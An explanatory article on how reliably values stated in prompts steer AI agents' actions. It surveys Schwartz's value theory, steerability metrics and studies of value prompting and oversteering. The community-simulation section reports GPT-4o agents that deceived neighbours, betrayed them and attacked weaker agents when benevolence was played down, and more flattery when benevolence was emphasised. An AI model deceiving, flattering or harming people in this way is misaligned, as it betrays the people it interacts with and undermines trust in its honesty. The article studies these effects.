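# Prompt steerability of AI agents: when a value stated in a prompt becomes action, and why some values steer more easily than others

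## What it means to steer an agent by stating a value

Prompt steerability is the degree to which a value stated in an AI agent's instructions turns into actions that fit the value. An agent here is a large language model (a program, such as GPT-4o, that generates text in response to text) that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, until it determines that the task is done. People rarely spell out every choice when they give an agent a task. They may instead state a general principle, such as that the user values frugality, and leave the agent to work out what that means when it buys milk or books a flight. Researchers disagree about how reliably this works, partly over facts and partly because they use one word for several different measurements.

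In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had web agents pick a coffee shop to work from, using a replica of the review site Yelp. The instructions said that the user, Sarah, values tradition in her daily life, and defined tradition as respect for and commitment to cultural, religious and familial customs. The line about Sarah is a value statement, meaning the words in a prompt that tell the agent which value to serve. One agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote that it would look for family-owned or long-established cafés, ran a search, and checked the descriptions for signs of ownership before it chose. Other runs began with the same intention, but the agent then searched for coffee shops, filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result, all of which it could have done without knowing anything about Sarah.

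Researchers call this a value-action gap, a mismatch between the value a model states or reasons about and what it then does.

### Where a value statement can get lost

The agent in the café task consists of a language model, which reads text (and often images) and produces text, and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and standing instructions. Most of the agents in this experiment used Browser-use, an open-source library that lets a model open pages and click on things. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the resulting page to the model, and the loop repeats. The full sequence of steps in one run is called the agent's trajectory. The system prompt holds standing instructions, usually from whoever deploys the agent, and the user prompt holds the current request. A value can be stated in either prompt.

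A value stated in a prompt has to survive several steps before it affects a click. First, the agent has to keep taking the value into account. Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that limited memory can make an agent lose earlier context on a long task. This risk is small in a café search of a few steps and larger in a long job in a code editor. Gradual departure from an instructed goal or constraint during a long task is called goal drift.

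The agent must then translate the value into features that a page displays, because Yelp has no filter for tradition. Family ownership is a reasonable translation. One agent in the experiment proposed a much weaker one, that higher ratings or certain price ranges might suggest a traditional setting. That agent had registered the value but lacked a good idea of how tradition looks on a review site. A star rating is a poor sign of tradition because it records what customers currently like.

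Experimenters can test translation separately from action. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) uses one prompt that asks the model only to pick which of two responses better matches a stated principle, and explicitly warns it that the question is not about its own preference. A second prompt asks the model to answer a question from that principle, as though it were a long-held view. A model that passes the first test but fails the second has grasped the principle without applying it. Both tests use written or multiple-choice answers, and neither involves tools.

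Even when an agent knows which action a value favors, other values may favor a different one. Suppose the café that has belonged to one family since 1950 has 3.8 stars and is a mile farther away than a new place with 4.7 stars and a discount. This is a value conflict, a task in which serving one value means sacrificing another. An agent told only that Sarah values tradition does not know how much farther she would walk or how much more she would pay for it.

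Finally, the agent has to act on its own conclusion. In the runs where the agent announced a search for family-owned cafés and then filtered by star rating, it failed either at this step or in the weighing. The logs don't show which, because they contain only the reasoning the model puts into words, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues caution that this does not reveal the whole process behind a choice.

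Psychologists describe a similar chain in people. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, holds that a value affects behaviour only once something activates it. The value then makes some actions more attractive than others, draws attention to the relevant parts of a situation, and encourages people to plan. The parallel is loose, because a person's important values carry feeling and come to mind easily as their own, while the agent reads about Sarah's tradition, which is someone else's value, in a line or two of text.

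### Values, preferences and Schwartz's circle

In this literature, a value is a general and lasting principle about what matters, which many different actions can serve. A preference is a concrete wish about the options at hand, and it points to a particular action. Gebreegziabher and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the page the agent is viewing. Universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature, could lead a shopper to a local business, an eco-friendly product or something that lasts longer, while the preference "vegan" leads to the vegan options. An agent can fail to follow either one by ignoring it, but it can also misapply a value while trying to comply, because it has to decide which action serves that value.

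The line between values and preferences is blurry. The same experiment defines frugality as disciplined restraint in acquiring goods and resourceful use of what one has, which sounds like a value. But in the shopping tasks, an agent counts as frugal if it picks the lowest price or applies a discount filter. That makes frugality close to "cost savings", which the experimenters list as a preference.

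Most studies that need a list of values take it from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz's theory defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. It distinguishes ten of them, here in their order around a circle:

| Value | Central goal | Part of the circle |
|---|---|---|
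| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
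| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The values form a circle, so universalism, the last on the list, is next to self-direction, the first. Neighbouring values share a motivation, so one action can often serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, pursuing power is compatible with pursuing achievement, but pursuing novelty undermines traditional customs. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. People rank the ten values very differently, but they differ much less in which values they find hard to combine.

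Tradition and conformity are so similar that Schwartz (2022) places them in a single wedge, with tradition on the outer edge because it conflicts more strongly with the opposing values. Both involve subordinating oneself to outside expectations. In conformity, these come from people one deals with and may change, while in tradition they come from past customs. The star filter was therefore the wrong tool for tradition in the café example. Ratings reflect what other people currently approve of, which is a fair sign of conformity, and agents in the same experiment used them that way when the instructions named conformity as Sarah's value.

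The circle also suggests that naming a single value may not be enough to steer an agent. Schwartz describes a laboratory game in which 90 participants in Israel chose how to divide money between themselves and an anonymous partner. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% made the cooperative choice. In each of the other groups, including people who rated both values high, the figure was between 35% and 43%. How highly someone rated benevolence was therefore a poor predictor of their choice unless one also knew how they rated power. A prompt that names one value leaves its rank relative to other values unspecified, so the agent has to settle that ranking in some other way.

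*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) treats the circle of ten values as a continuum, like the colour wheel, so any division of it is partly arbitrary. The paper divides it into 19 narrower values. These finer distinctions can matter, because a prompt that names only "security" covers both the security of society and personal security. In one study of people in Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the security of society strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal security did not predict it.

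Schwartz's theory describes human motivation, and a model trained on human text may not share that structure. Studies of AI agents also use only parts of the theory. Of the six values that Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested, universalism, conformity and tradition have Schwartz's definitions, while frugality, convenience and innovation come from consumer research and the psychology of work. Frugality is not on Schwartz's circle, so the theory makes no direct prediction about which values it conflicts with.

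### From a definition to a number

Gebreegziabher and colleagues define prompt steerability as "the degree to which value articulation in the prompt translates into value-consistent action". They offer the phrase as advice to people who evaluate agents, at the end of an experiment with four web agents on replica shopping, travel and dining sites, and give no formula for it. Because the definition concerns action, an agent that writes about the importance of tradition but then sorts options by star rating has low steerability. The definition is less clear about how to judge the "degree" of steering. An agent that buys the cheapest milk after reading that its user is frugal has acted in line with the value, but it may have bought the same milk anyway.

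*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), published two years earlier, treats that problem formally but does not cover action. It defines an evaluation profile as the distribution of scores a model's outputs receive on the traits of interest, given a fixed set of prompts. The profile without any steering is the baseline. A steering function is any rule that rewrites the prompts, in this case by adding statements to the system prompt. Scoring the model's outputs on the rewritten prompts gives a second profile. Steerability is how far steering can move this second profile from the baseline.

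One benchmark of prompt steerability opens the system prompt with "You abide by the following principles:" and then lists *k* statements, where *k* is the steering budget. To steer towards conscientiousness, for example, the principles might concern tidiness and thorough work. The user prompt then presents a different statement, such as one about taking a haphazard approach to tasks, and asks the model to answer yes or no to whether it would say it. Together, the answers produce a curve between 0 and 1 that shows the model's estimated tendency and how certain that estimate is. Statements clearly connected to the trait count for more, and a statement whose label is no better than chance adds nothing.

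Take a single trait and steer it in the positive direction. Its two extremes are the profiles in which every answer goes one way. Let $D_0$ be the distance from the baseline profile to the positive extreme, $D_k$ the distance that remains after $k$ statements, and $D_{\max}$ the distance between the two extremes. The steerability index is

$$\gamma_k=\frac{D_0-D_k}{D_{\max}}$$

where each $D$ is a Wasserstein distance, a measure of how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The numerator is the ground that the statements have gained towards the extreme. A matching index covers the negative direction. Both run from −1 to 1, and a value below zero means that the model moved the wrong way.

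If we reduce each profile to a single number between 0 and 1, the formula becomes the steered score minus the baseline score, which is the steering gain. Miehling and colleagues describe the index as movement relative to the model's capacity for steering, but the formula divides by the whole range between the extremes, not by the headroom, which is the distance from the baseline to the highest possible score. A model that starts at 0.9 can therefore reach at most 0.1 on the positive index, even if it follows the prompt completely.

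The benchmark's results are dated, since it tested six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft, all of the 2024 generation or older, whose weights anyone can download. Their baselines were often far from the neutral midpoint, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini started near one end of the scale on openness. The models also moved further in the negative direction than in the positive. A single statement moved Meta's Llama-3-8B by an average of 0.56 in the negative direction and 0.22 in the positive, and IBM's Granite-7B by 0.16 and 0.05. Some of this asymmetry may reflect the baselines, because the index measures gain over the full range and a model that starts high on a trait has more room to move down than up. Adding statements usually moved the models further, and the stronger models levelled off after fewer statements, though Phi-3-medium sometimes moved back as more were added.

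Newer models seem far easier to steer, at least in text. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), which covers systems as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that an explicit guiding instruction raised the targeted value to first place in all 20 combinations of model and value, including power and hedonism, which the models did not initially favour. However, the measure has changed along with the models. A first-place ranking doesn't show how far a value moved, and a value that starts in second place needs only a small shift to reach first.

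Miehling and colleagues chose prompts because anyone can use them. Activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal numerical state, and further training generally shift behaviour more, but both require access that ordinary users do not have.

### What else moves

An index that measures one trait misses changes in the others. To capture those changes, *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) treats a request as an arrow in a space with several dimensions. The task is text rewriting, and the dimensions are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, all of which simple rules can compute. The original text is a point $z_0$, the text the user wants is $z^*$, and the model's output is $\hat z$. Steering error is the straight-line distance from $\hat z$ to $z^*$.

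That error has two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, where the model moves the right way but too far or not far enough. Side effects are the error perpendicular to that direction, meaning changes nobody asked for. In the paper's example, the request is to make the sentence "Cats are animals" harder to read and a little longer. "Cats are classified as *Felis catus*" would satisfy it. A chatty version saying that felines are "like, totally a whole other sort of animal" would be too long and would fail to raise the difficulty as requested.

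Side effects were harder to reduce than miscalibration. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the main comparison, had a median steering error of 0.452, against 0.770 for a baseline that picked targets at random. Its median side-effect score was 0.718, which measures how much of the model's change to a text was in directions the request didn't call for, with 0 meaning no side effects. More detailed prompts for a smaller Llama model cut miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444 but left the side effects severe. This was partly because some text properties were entangled. When told to make a text harder to read, the model also made it more formal, and it did worse on requests that went against this pairing (harder but less formal, error 0.535) than on requests that went along with it (0.404).

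Chang and colleagues tested neither values nor agents, so their framework is only a useful analogy here. In the café task, miscalibration would be an agent that rejects every place founded after 1900, or one that counts a five-year-old chain as established. A side effect would be an agent that picks an old family café at three times the price, though nothing in the instructions suggested that price no longer mattered. The circle gives some reason to expect entanglement too, because steering an agent toward tradition will also steer it toward conformity if it has trouble telling them apart. Experiments are needed to show whether agents do this. Miscalibration already has a direct counterpart in research on values, since *VALUEFLOW* (2026) steers models to a set intensity, from strong rejection to strong endorsement, whereas most studies only push in a direction.

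Side effects of steering don't show up in some scores because of how the scores are calculated. *Model vs. User* (2026), a study of value trade-offs in conversations of up to ten turns, reports the difference between two value scores. That difference can grow because one score rose, the other fell, or both changed.

### Which value is "more steerable"?

Suppose an experimenter runs the same agent many times on shopping and dining tasks, with and without a value statement in the prompt, and measures the share of choices that fit the value. In this invented example, 80% of the agent's choices are frugal and 10% are traditional without a value statement. Adding "the user values frugality" raises the frugal share to 90%. Adding "the user values tradition" instead raises the traditional share to 50%.

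| Measure | Frugality | Tradition | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance (score with the statement) | 90% | 50% | Frugality |
| Steering gain (score minus baseline) | 10 points | 40 points | Tradition |
| Share of headroom (gain divided by room left) | 10 of 20, or 50% | 40 of 90, or 44% | Frugality, slightly |

Which value is "more steerable" therefore depends on the measure, and all three measures are defensible. If Sarah is frugal, she cares about compliance, because she gets what she wants nine times out of ten and doesn't care that the agent already leaned that way. Someone who wants to know what the sentence in the prompt accomplished needs the gain, because compliance also counts what the agent would have done without it. In the simplified reading above, the index of Miehling and colleagues would be 0.10 for frugality and 0.40 for tradition, matching the gain. Share of headroom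 corrects for the fact that frugality could rise by only 20 points, but it is the most fragile of the three measures. If frugality went from 98% to 99% in a hundred runs, the share of headroom would again be 50%, even though only one purchase had changed.

The direction of the invented baselines is plausible, since agents in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues tended towards low prices and high ratings when the prompt stated no value.

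*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) measures steerability without using the model's baseline. It gives a model the same scenarios under two opposed prompts, one favouring government power and the other individual rights, and takes the gap between the average answers as the model's steerability. A model whose baseline lies at one extreme can still show a wide gap, because the opposite prompt can move its answers a long way. The study treats a high score as susceptibility to manipulation by prompt.

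All of these measures take for granted that the right choice was available. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, pull the two issues apart. Let $r^*_X$ be the value to the user of the best result imaginable, $r^*_S$ the value of the best result the model is able to produce, and $r$ the value of what the user actually gets out of it. Then

$$r^*_X-r=(r^*_X-r^*_S)+(r^*_S-r)$$

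The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. To measure the steerability gap alone, researchers showed people an image that a model had generated and asked them to prompt the same model to reproduce it, which ensured that the model could produce the target. Other raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. In a smaller test, people tried to get language models to reproduce a reworded news headline, and raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results. A small steerability gap does not by itself make a model useful. A model that can produce only one output has no steerability gap, because users always get the best output it can produce, but that output is useless to nearly all of them.

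What an agent can do depends on the website as well as the model. If no café in the listings is old or family-owned, the agent can't find one however the prompt describes Sarah, and a score that counts the run against the agent's steerability reflects the available cafés instead. The invented figures assumed that both values could reach 100%. If only 60% of the tasks contained a traditional option, tradition's headroom would shrink from 90 points to 50. Its gain of 40 points would then cover 80% of that headroom, and tradition would overtake frugality on the third measure too.

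## The view that a clear statement of the value is enough

The simplest explanation of the failures in the café task is that the agents needed better instructions. Language models train on a lot of text by and about people who value tradition, power or pleasure, so a model should know how such a person would answer a question or settle a dilemma. If so, a prompt only needs to name the value and explain what it means, and the model can work out what to do. Experiments on more than 20 models support this view, although most of these experiments measure written answers rather than actions.

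### Value prompting

Value prompting means opening a task with a short description of a person who has one dominant value. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) tried an early version on six models, using a 57-item questionnaire that measures the 19 narrower values of Schwartz's refined theory. Each item describes someone, such as a person who finds it important to take care of those close to them, and the model rates its similarity to that person from 1 to 6.

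The "Value Anchor" prompt adds the words "Answer as a person that is", followed by a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws". The phrases come from a different questionnaire, so the prompt does not just repeat the wording of the items the model answers. Other prompts gave the model a name, a set of demographic details, a persona the model had written, or no identity at all. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times with each prompt.

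The researchers wanted to know whether the answers fit together as people's answers do. Someone who rates novelty highly tends to rate independence highly too, and obedience lower. Rozen and colleagues turned these correlations into a flat map on which values that rise and fall together lie close to each other. They then aligned each model's map with one drawn from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and added up the squared distances that remained. Zero would be a perfect match. These are the results with the models' sampling randomness set to its minimum:

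| Model | No identity | Name only | Value Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | no result | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The Value Anchor gave the closest match in every comparison except one, Gemma 2 27B at a higher randomness setting, where demographic details did slightly better (0.15 against 0.17). When given no identity, GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first among the 19 values, while people rank it 16th. It ranked caring for close others 18th, while people rank it first.

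Rozen and colleagues also found why the anchor works. The anchored value received the highest score, and the other scores fell steadily with distance around the circle in every model except Gemma 2 9B. An anchor therefore also raises neighbouring values, at least in questionnaire answers, which is the entanglement expected from the circle. This helps when simulating people, because those who value tradition usually value conformity too, but it may be a side effect when serving one person. Sarah might love old family cafés but not care about other people's approval, and a prompt that mentions only tradition would leave that out.

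Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, wrote fuller prompts and also asked about behaviour. Their prompt for power begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and describes power as status, prestige and control over people and resources. They asked seven open-weight models more than five million questions. The largest model was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

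Comparing the answers with a human population required choosing how many simulated people should hold each value. The average similarity to the human value map was 79 out of 100 when the ten values had equal shares, and 83 when the mix followed human surveys. About 53% of people in those surveys have no single dominant value, and the model without a value prompt represented them.

The same models then answered five questionnaires about behaviour and personality. One contains a game in which the player has 15 shekels and can keep them or give them up. If the player gives them up, an anonymous partner receives 15 shekels and a social cause receives another 15. For each questionnaire, the researchers calculated how strongly each value correlated with each behaviour among the simulated people, and compared this grid of correlations with the corresponding grid from human studies:

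$$S_B=\rho\left(\mathrm{vec}(C^{(H)}),\ \mathrm{vec}(C^{(M)})\right)$$

Here $C^{(H)}$ is the human grid, $C^{(M)}$ is the model's grid, vec turns a grid into a single list, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two lists. A score of 1 means values and behaviours go together in the same pattern in the model's answers as in people's.

| Questionnaire | Average over seven models |
|---|---|
| Charity game | 0.78 |
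| Everyday behaviour | 0.73 |
| Personality | 0.64 |
| Choice of causes to donate to | 0.45 |
| Helping and sharing | 0.39 |

Qwen3-235B did best overall, averaging 0.68. Llama-3-8B scored about zero on helping and sharing, so describing a value did not reliably produce human-like answers in the smaller models.

Clarity did matter, as this view predicts. When Yehudai and colleagues named the value without describing it, opposing values separated less consistently. They also replaced the value prompt with a values questionnaire that a value-prompted model had filled in, and the average match with human behaviour patterns fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored nearly the same either way (0.68 and 0.66), but Qwen3-235B dropped from 0.56 to 0.17. An agent that has to infer a user's values from indirect evidence may therefore do much worse than one that reads a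 plain description.

These questionnaires measure self-reports and hypothetical choices rather than actual behaviour. The model reports how often it helps others or answers that it would give the money away, but it handles no real money and uses no tools. Some of the human comparison data are also limited, since the data for the charity game come from 46 business students.

The score is also weak because a correlation captures the pattern of a relationship better than its size. Suppose people who value power keep the 15 shekels somewhat more often than others, while a model playing such a person keeps them every time. Both grids will show a positive link between power and keeping the money, so $S_B$ can be high even though the model exaggerates the effect.

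### Values in conflict

A model can approve of nearly everything on a questionnaire, because it can rate kindness highly without rating success any lower. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, by researchers at East China Normal University, prevents this by making each value compete with another.

The researchers took the conflicts from Schwartz's circle of values. Pairing each of power and achievement with each of universalism and benevolence gives four conflicts. Pairing self-direction, stimulation and hedonism with security, conformity and tradition in the same way would give nine more, but they left out hedonism against security because hedonism conflicts mainly with conformity and tradition. That makes 12 conflicts.

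They wrote three scenarios for each conflict, set in public, professional and personal life. In one scenario about achievement and benevolence, an athlete about to set a world record sees a rival collapse, and stopping to help means losing the record. GPT-4o filled in details such as the sport and the accident to produce five versions of each of the 36 scenarios.

Ten models then answered under three conditions. The neutral prompt asks what the people in the scenario should do and why. The "pro" prompt asks the model to play someone who holds the value and to propose a decision, and the "con" prompt does the same for the competing value. For achievement, the pro role is an athlete focused on legacy and records, and the con role is a sportsman who puts compassion above victory. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 6 for how much its author resembled someone guided by the value. Its scores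 correlated with those of human raters at 0.75, about as well as the raters' scores correlated with each other (0.76). The researchers subtracted each model's average score, so zero marks a typical score for that model.

If prompts can steer expressed values, the scores $S$ should come out in this order:

$$S_{\text{pro}}>S_{\text{neutral}}>S_{\text{con}}$$

Scores were in the right order, highest under the pro prompt and lowest under the con prompt, in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value. If the prompts had no effect, chance would produce this order about one time in six. Four of the seven exceptions involve universalism, which the models favoured so strongly under the neutral prompt that the pro prompt had almost no room to raise its score. Averaged over models and values, answers scored 1.68 above the model's mean under the pro prompt and 0.78 below it under the con prompt.

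The count of 93 treats a tiny shift and a huge one alike, however, as a few of the results show:

| Model and value | Con | Neutral | Pro | Expected order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, power | −1.91 | −1.41 | 2.42 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, power | −1.98 | −1.95 | −0.42 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, universalism | 0.62 | 1.75 | 1.82 | Yes |
| Qwen3-Max, universalism | −1.34 | 2.09 | 1.92 | No |

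GPT-5.6 Sol passed the ordering test for all ten values. Yet even in the role of a power-seeking strategist, its answers scored lower on power than its average answer scored on the value being judged. The same was true of hedonism. On average across the ten values, the pro role raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's published scores by 1.70 points from neutral and GPT-5.6 Sol's by only 0.75.

The targeted value ranked first in all 20 cases when the researchers used a more forceful prompt, though it was already first in two of them. They instructed the model to act as an individual "strictly governed by a single supreme principle", then named and defined the value. Before this prompt, power ranked ninth for GPT-5.2 and tenth for Qwen3-Max, while hedonism ranked tenth for GPT-5.2 and ninth for Qwen3-Max. The researchers tested only these two models.

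This is the best evidence that a prompt alone can overturn a model's default ranking of values, at least in what it writes, but few people want an agent that puts one principle above all others.

The researchers also compared an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, before and after its training to follow instructions. Both versions shifted in the expected direction when they took on a role. This result is consistent with the idea that models learn how to speak for a value from ordinary text, though one pair of models isn't enough to establish it.

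A model that argues for a value may not act on it. A law student assigned to argue for the prosecution will sound like a prosecutor, but we learn little from her speech about how she would vote on a jury. Models given the pro and con prompts are likewise arguing an assigned side. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to assess the claim that prioritising a given value is essential for social progress, and to discuss that value's benefits. Even with this prompting, the answers were slightly negative about power (−0.06) and conformity (−0.11) on a scale from −2 to +2. The researchers conclude that a model can go along with a value it does not endorse.

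Sarah needs her agent to keep tradition in mind on the fourth web page, when nobody is asking for an argument about it, but she doesn't need the agent to endorse tradition. The value-conflict study can't show whether an agent will do this, because each result comes from a single written reply to a single question. Its stated limitations include the lack of tests involving choices among several values over many turns.

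The study's other results suggest that the form of the question matters a good deal. When the models went from rating abstract descriptions of people to giving advice in concrete conflicts, tradition and benevolence gained priority in all ten models, while power and conformity lost it in nine. A model's questionnaire profile is therefore an uncertain guide even to its written advice. When another prompt declared an emergency and demanded an immediate, binding choice, security rose and hedonism fell in all ten models, although the prompt favoured neither side. The study did not combine the emergency with an instruction to hold a particular value, so it is unknown which would have the stronger effect.

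### Communities of agents

A better test would let a model act and have the results affect what happens to it next. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this by placing 25 GPT-4o agents in a simulated community with scarce resources.

Each simulated day, an agent looks at its surroundings, exchanges messages with its neighbours, chooses what to do and writes a summary for its memory, which covers the last three days. Agents earn resources by working at one of three factories. A factory needs enough workers to run efficiently, but its workers split the output equally, so each gets less when it is crowded. An agent starts with seven to nine units of resources and uses about one a day. It disappears from the community when it no longer has enough for the day.

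Agents can also give resources away or attack each other. The chance that an attack succeeds is

$$P=\sigma(\xi_1-\xi_2)$$

where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the resources of the attacker and the target, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal resources give even odds. A successful attacker takes everything the target has, and the target is out of the simulation.

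The researchers varied a statement in the agents' prompts that either emphasised or played down one of Schwartz's ten values. The population quickly collapsed when they played down benevolence or security for every agent, and stabilised when they emphasised either value. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low, and conformity made almost no difference. In one run that emphasised benevolence, an agent answered a neighbour's request by sending resources and a message about supporting each other. In a run that played benevolence down, an agent picked out a weaker neighbour, sent messages that hid its intentions, and attacked.

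The pattern held across runs. Betrayal became more frequent when the prompt emphasised power (a correlation of 0.87) and less frequent when the prompt played power down (−0.87). Deception changed in the same way. The strength of a community's social ties, measured as the frequency of cooperation minus that of betrayal, fell from 0.9 to 0.7 as more of its agents were told to value power.

Unlike a questionnaire answer, a gift or an attack changes what everyone can do the next day, so the view that a clear statement is enough has some support beyond single replies. But the simulation makes steering unusually easy. Its software puts the value statement back into the prompt at each stage of the day's decisions, so the agent never has to remember it. (Harnesses for practical work can do something similar with skill files, which are saved instructions that an agent loads for a task.) The list of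 possible actions is also short, and some suit particular values almost perfectly, such as a gift for benevolence or an attack for power, whereas Yelp has no action that suits tradition so closely.

Emphasising a value can also change behaviour without moving it towards that value. Emphasising power went with more betrayal, but also with somewhat more cooperation (0.67). Emphasising benevolence went with more flattery and undue agreement (0.79). Emphasising tradition went with more cooperation (0.93) and a smaller population, but it is hard to say whether either result is "traditional", because a new community of factory workers with three days of memory has few inherited customs to respect.

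Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt meant to change one value may also change others. GPT-5 identified the betrayals and deceptions in the logs, and the researchers treat its labels as descriptions of patterns, not as claims about the agents' intentions. They deliberately chose a harsh environment, and benevolence may matter less to a community that has plenty of resources or working institutions.

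### Prompts and internal methods

Miehling and colleagues considered prompting generally weaker than activation steering and further training, which act on the model itself. Prompting has done better in more recent comparisons, and it remains a strong baseline on RealControlBench, a benchmark from October 2026.

SteerEval, from March 2026, finds that control weakens as targets become more specific. This is a concern for steering agents by value, because "tradition" is a general target but an agent has to take a specific action, such as choosing one café out of forty. Success at making a model's answers sound traditional may not carry over to that choice.

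Training has a clearer advantage when the goal is to reproduce the behaviour of particular people. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, built a test from 1.1 million records from 15,571 users of Yelp, Reddit and the location-sharing service Foursquare. A simulated user has to reproduce the real user's next review, comment or visit. In the researchers' own system, a small model fine-tuned on such records proposes several actions, and a separate "verifier", also trained on human data, picks the one that best fits the person's values.

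This system predicted the location of a visit correctly 32% of the time, compared with 2% to 5% for agents that relied on prompts alone. Fine-tuning without the verifier reached 23%, so most of the gain came from the training data. The best prompted agents were slightly better at predicting the sentiment of reviews (38% against 36%). The comparison is not exact, because the prompted agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and the trained ones on Qwen2.5-7B. Predicting where a stranger will go next also depends heavily on knowing their habits, which a value statement does not contain.

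### Oversteering

The agents that sorted cafés by star rating paid too little attention to a value, but a prompt can also push a model too far. Zhang, Sun and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-4o in the role of an urban IT professional. The prompt gave the character a self-direction score of 0.9 and a hedonism score that the researchers varied from 0.2 to 0.6. The character has spent a long day debugging code, has eaten chips for lunch and a heavy burger for dinner, and feels groggy and stressed. For the evening, the character can go to the gym, have a late meal, go home to sleep, or go to a bar with friends.

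In 100 trials, GPT-4o chose the gym almost every time when hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and 93% of the time when it was 0.6. The researchers argue that even highly self-directed people often prefer to rest after such a day, and that the model gave too much weight to the dominant value.

The researchers call the case preliminary. They report no trials without value scores, so the gym may simply be GPT-4o's usual advice to anyone who has sat still all day and eaten junk food. Whether the gym is the self-directed choice is also debatable, since a person who thinks independently might well decide to go to bed. The researchers also did not ask any people what they would do in this situation. Still, raising the hedonism score from 0.2 to 0.5 made almost no difference. A user who states how strongly they hold two values, hoping for a compromise, may find that the agent follows only one.

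Their larger experiment gives firmer evidence of exaggeration. They prompted agents to reason about a user's psychology before acting, then inferred the simulated users' values from what the agents wrote. These values varied 7% more than real users' values with the least reasoning, 35% less with more reasoning, and 41% less at the highest setting. The averages also drifted towards the ends of the scale, so the simulated users became stereotypes.

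If an agent fails to take tradition into account, an obvious remedy is to make it think about the value at every step, but the extra reasoning can have mixed effects. In one task, it raised the accuracy of predicted review ratings from 36% to between 42% and 43%, but the same prompts also made the simulated people more alike.

"The user values tradition" is hard to act on largely because it doesn't specify how much the user would give up for it. Sarah could add that she won't walk more than ten minutes or pay more than six dollars for a coffee. Those additions are preferences, and they leave the agent less to judge than a value statement alone.

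## The view that a stated value changes words more than actions

A prompt may get a model to write like a traditional or selfish person without changing its choices. On this view, the web agents that named tradition and then sorted cafés by star rating are typical. Researchers have tested this mainly with multiple-choice questions and economic games, where the payoffs are points or dollars that exist only in the prompt.

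### What models endorse and what they pick

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) built a test called ValueActionLens that compares the values a model endorses with the actions it picks. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health, work and religion, to get 132 scenarios. They paired each scenario with 56 specific values, such as "loyal", "wealth" and "choosing own goals", which Schwartz groups under ten broad values. For each pair, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. In the health scenarios, for example, a person who values social power decides which doctor the family will visit and makes sure everyone complies. Reviewers from nine of the countries checked a sample of 90 actions and judged that 88% fit the value as intended.

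The model does two tasks. In one, it answers as a person from a given country and rates how much it agrees with each value in a context such as politics. In the other, it is shown the two actions for the same value in shuffled order and picks one. The tasks run separately, so the model can't see its ratings when it picks an action. Each question comes in eight wordings, and the researchers average the answers.

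They compare the two tasks with three measures. The alignment rate first reduces every answer to "agree" or "disagree" and then calculates an F1 score, a common measure of how well two sets of labels match:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,n_{DD}}{2\,n_{DD}+n_{AD}+n_{DA}}$$

Here $n_{DD}$ counts the cases where the model rejects the value and picks the action against it, $n_{AD}$ counts those where it endorses the value but picks the action against it, and $n_{DA}$ counts the reverse. The alignment distance is the absolute difference between the two answers before they are reduced to these categories, so it also registers mild disagreements. The alignment ranking sorts the 56 values by that distance to show where the gap is widest in a given country or topic.

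The paper mentions six models in places, but its main results cover seven. The alignment rates here are averages over the 12 countries:

| Model | Alignment rate | Endorses value, picks action against it | Rejects value, picks action for it | Share of 7,392 cases mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
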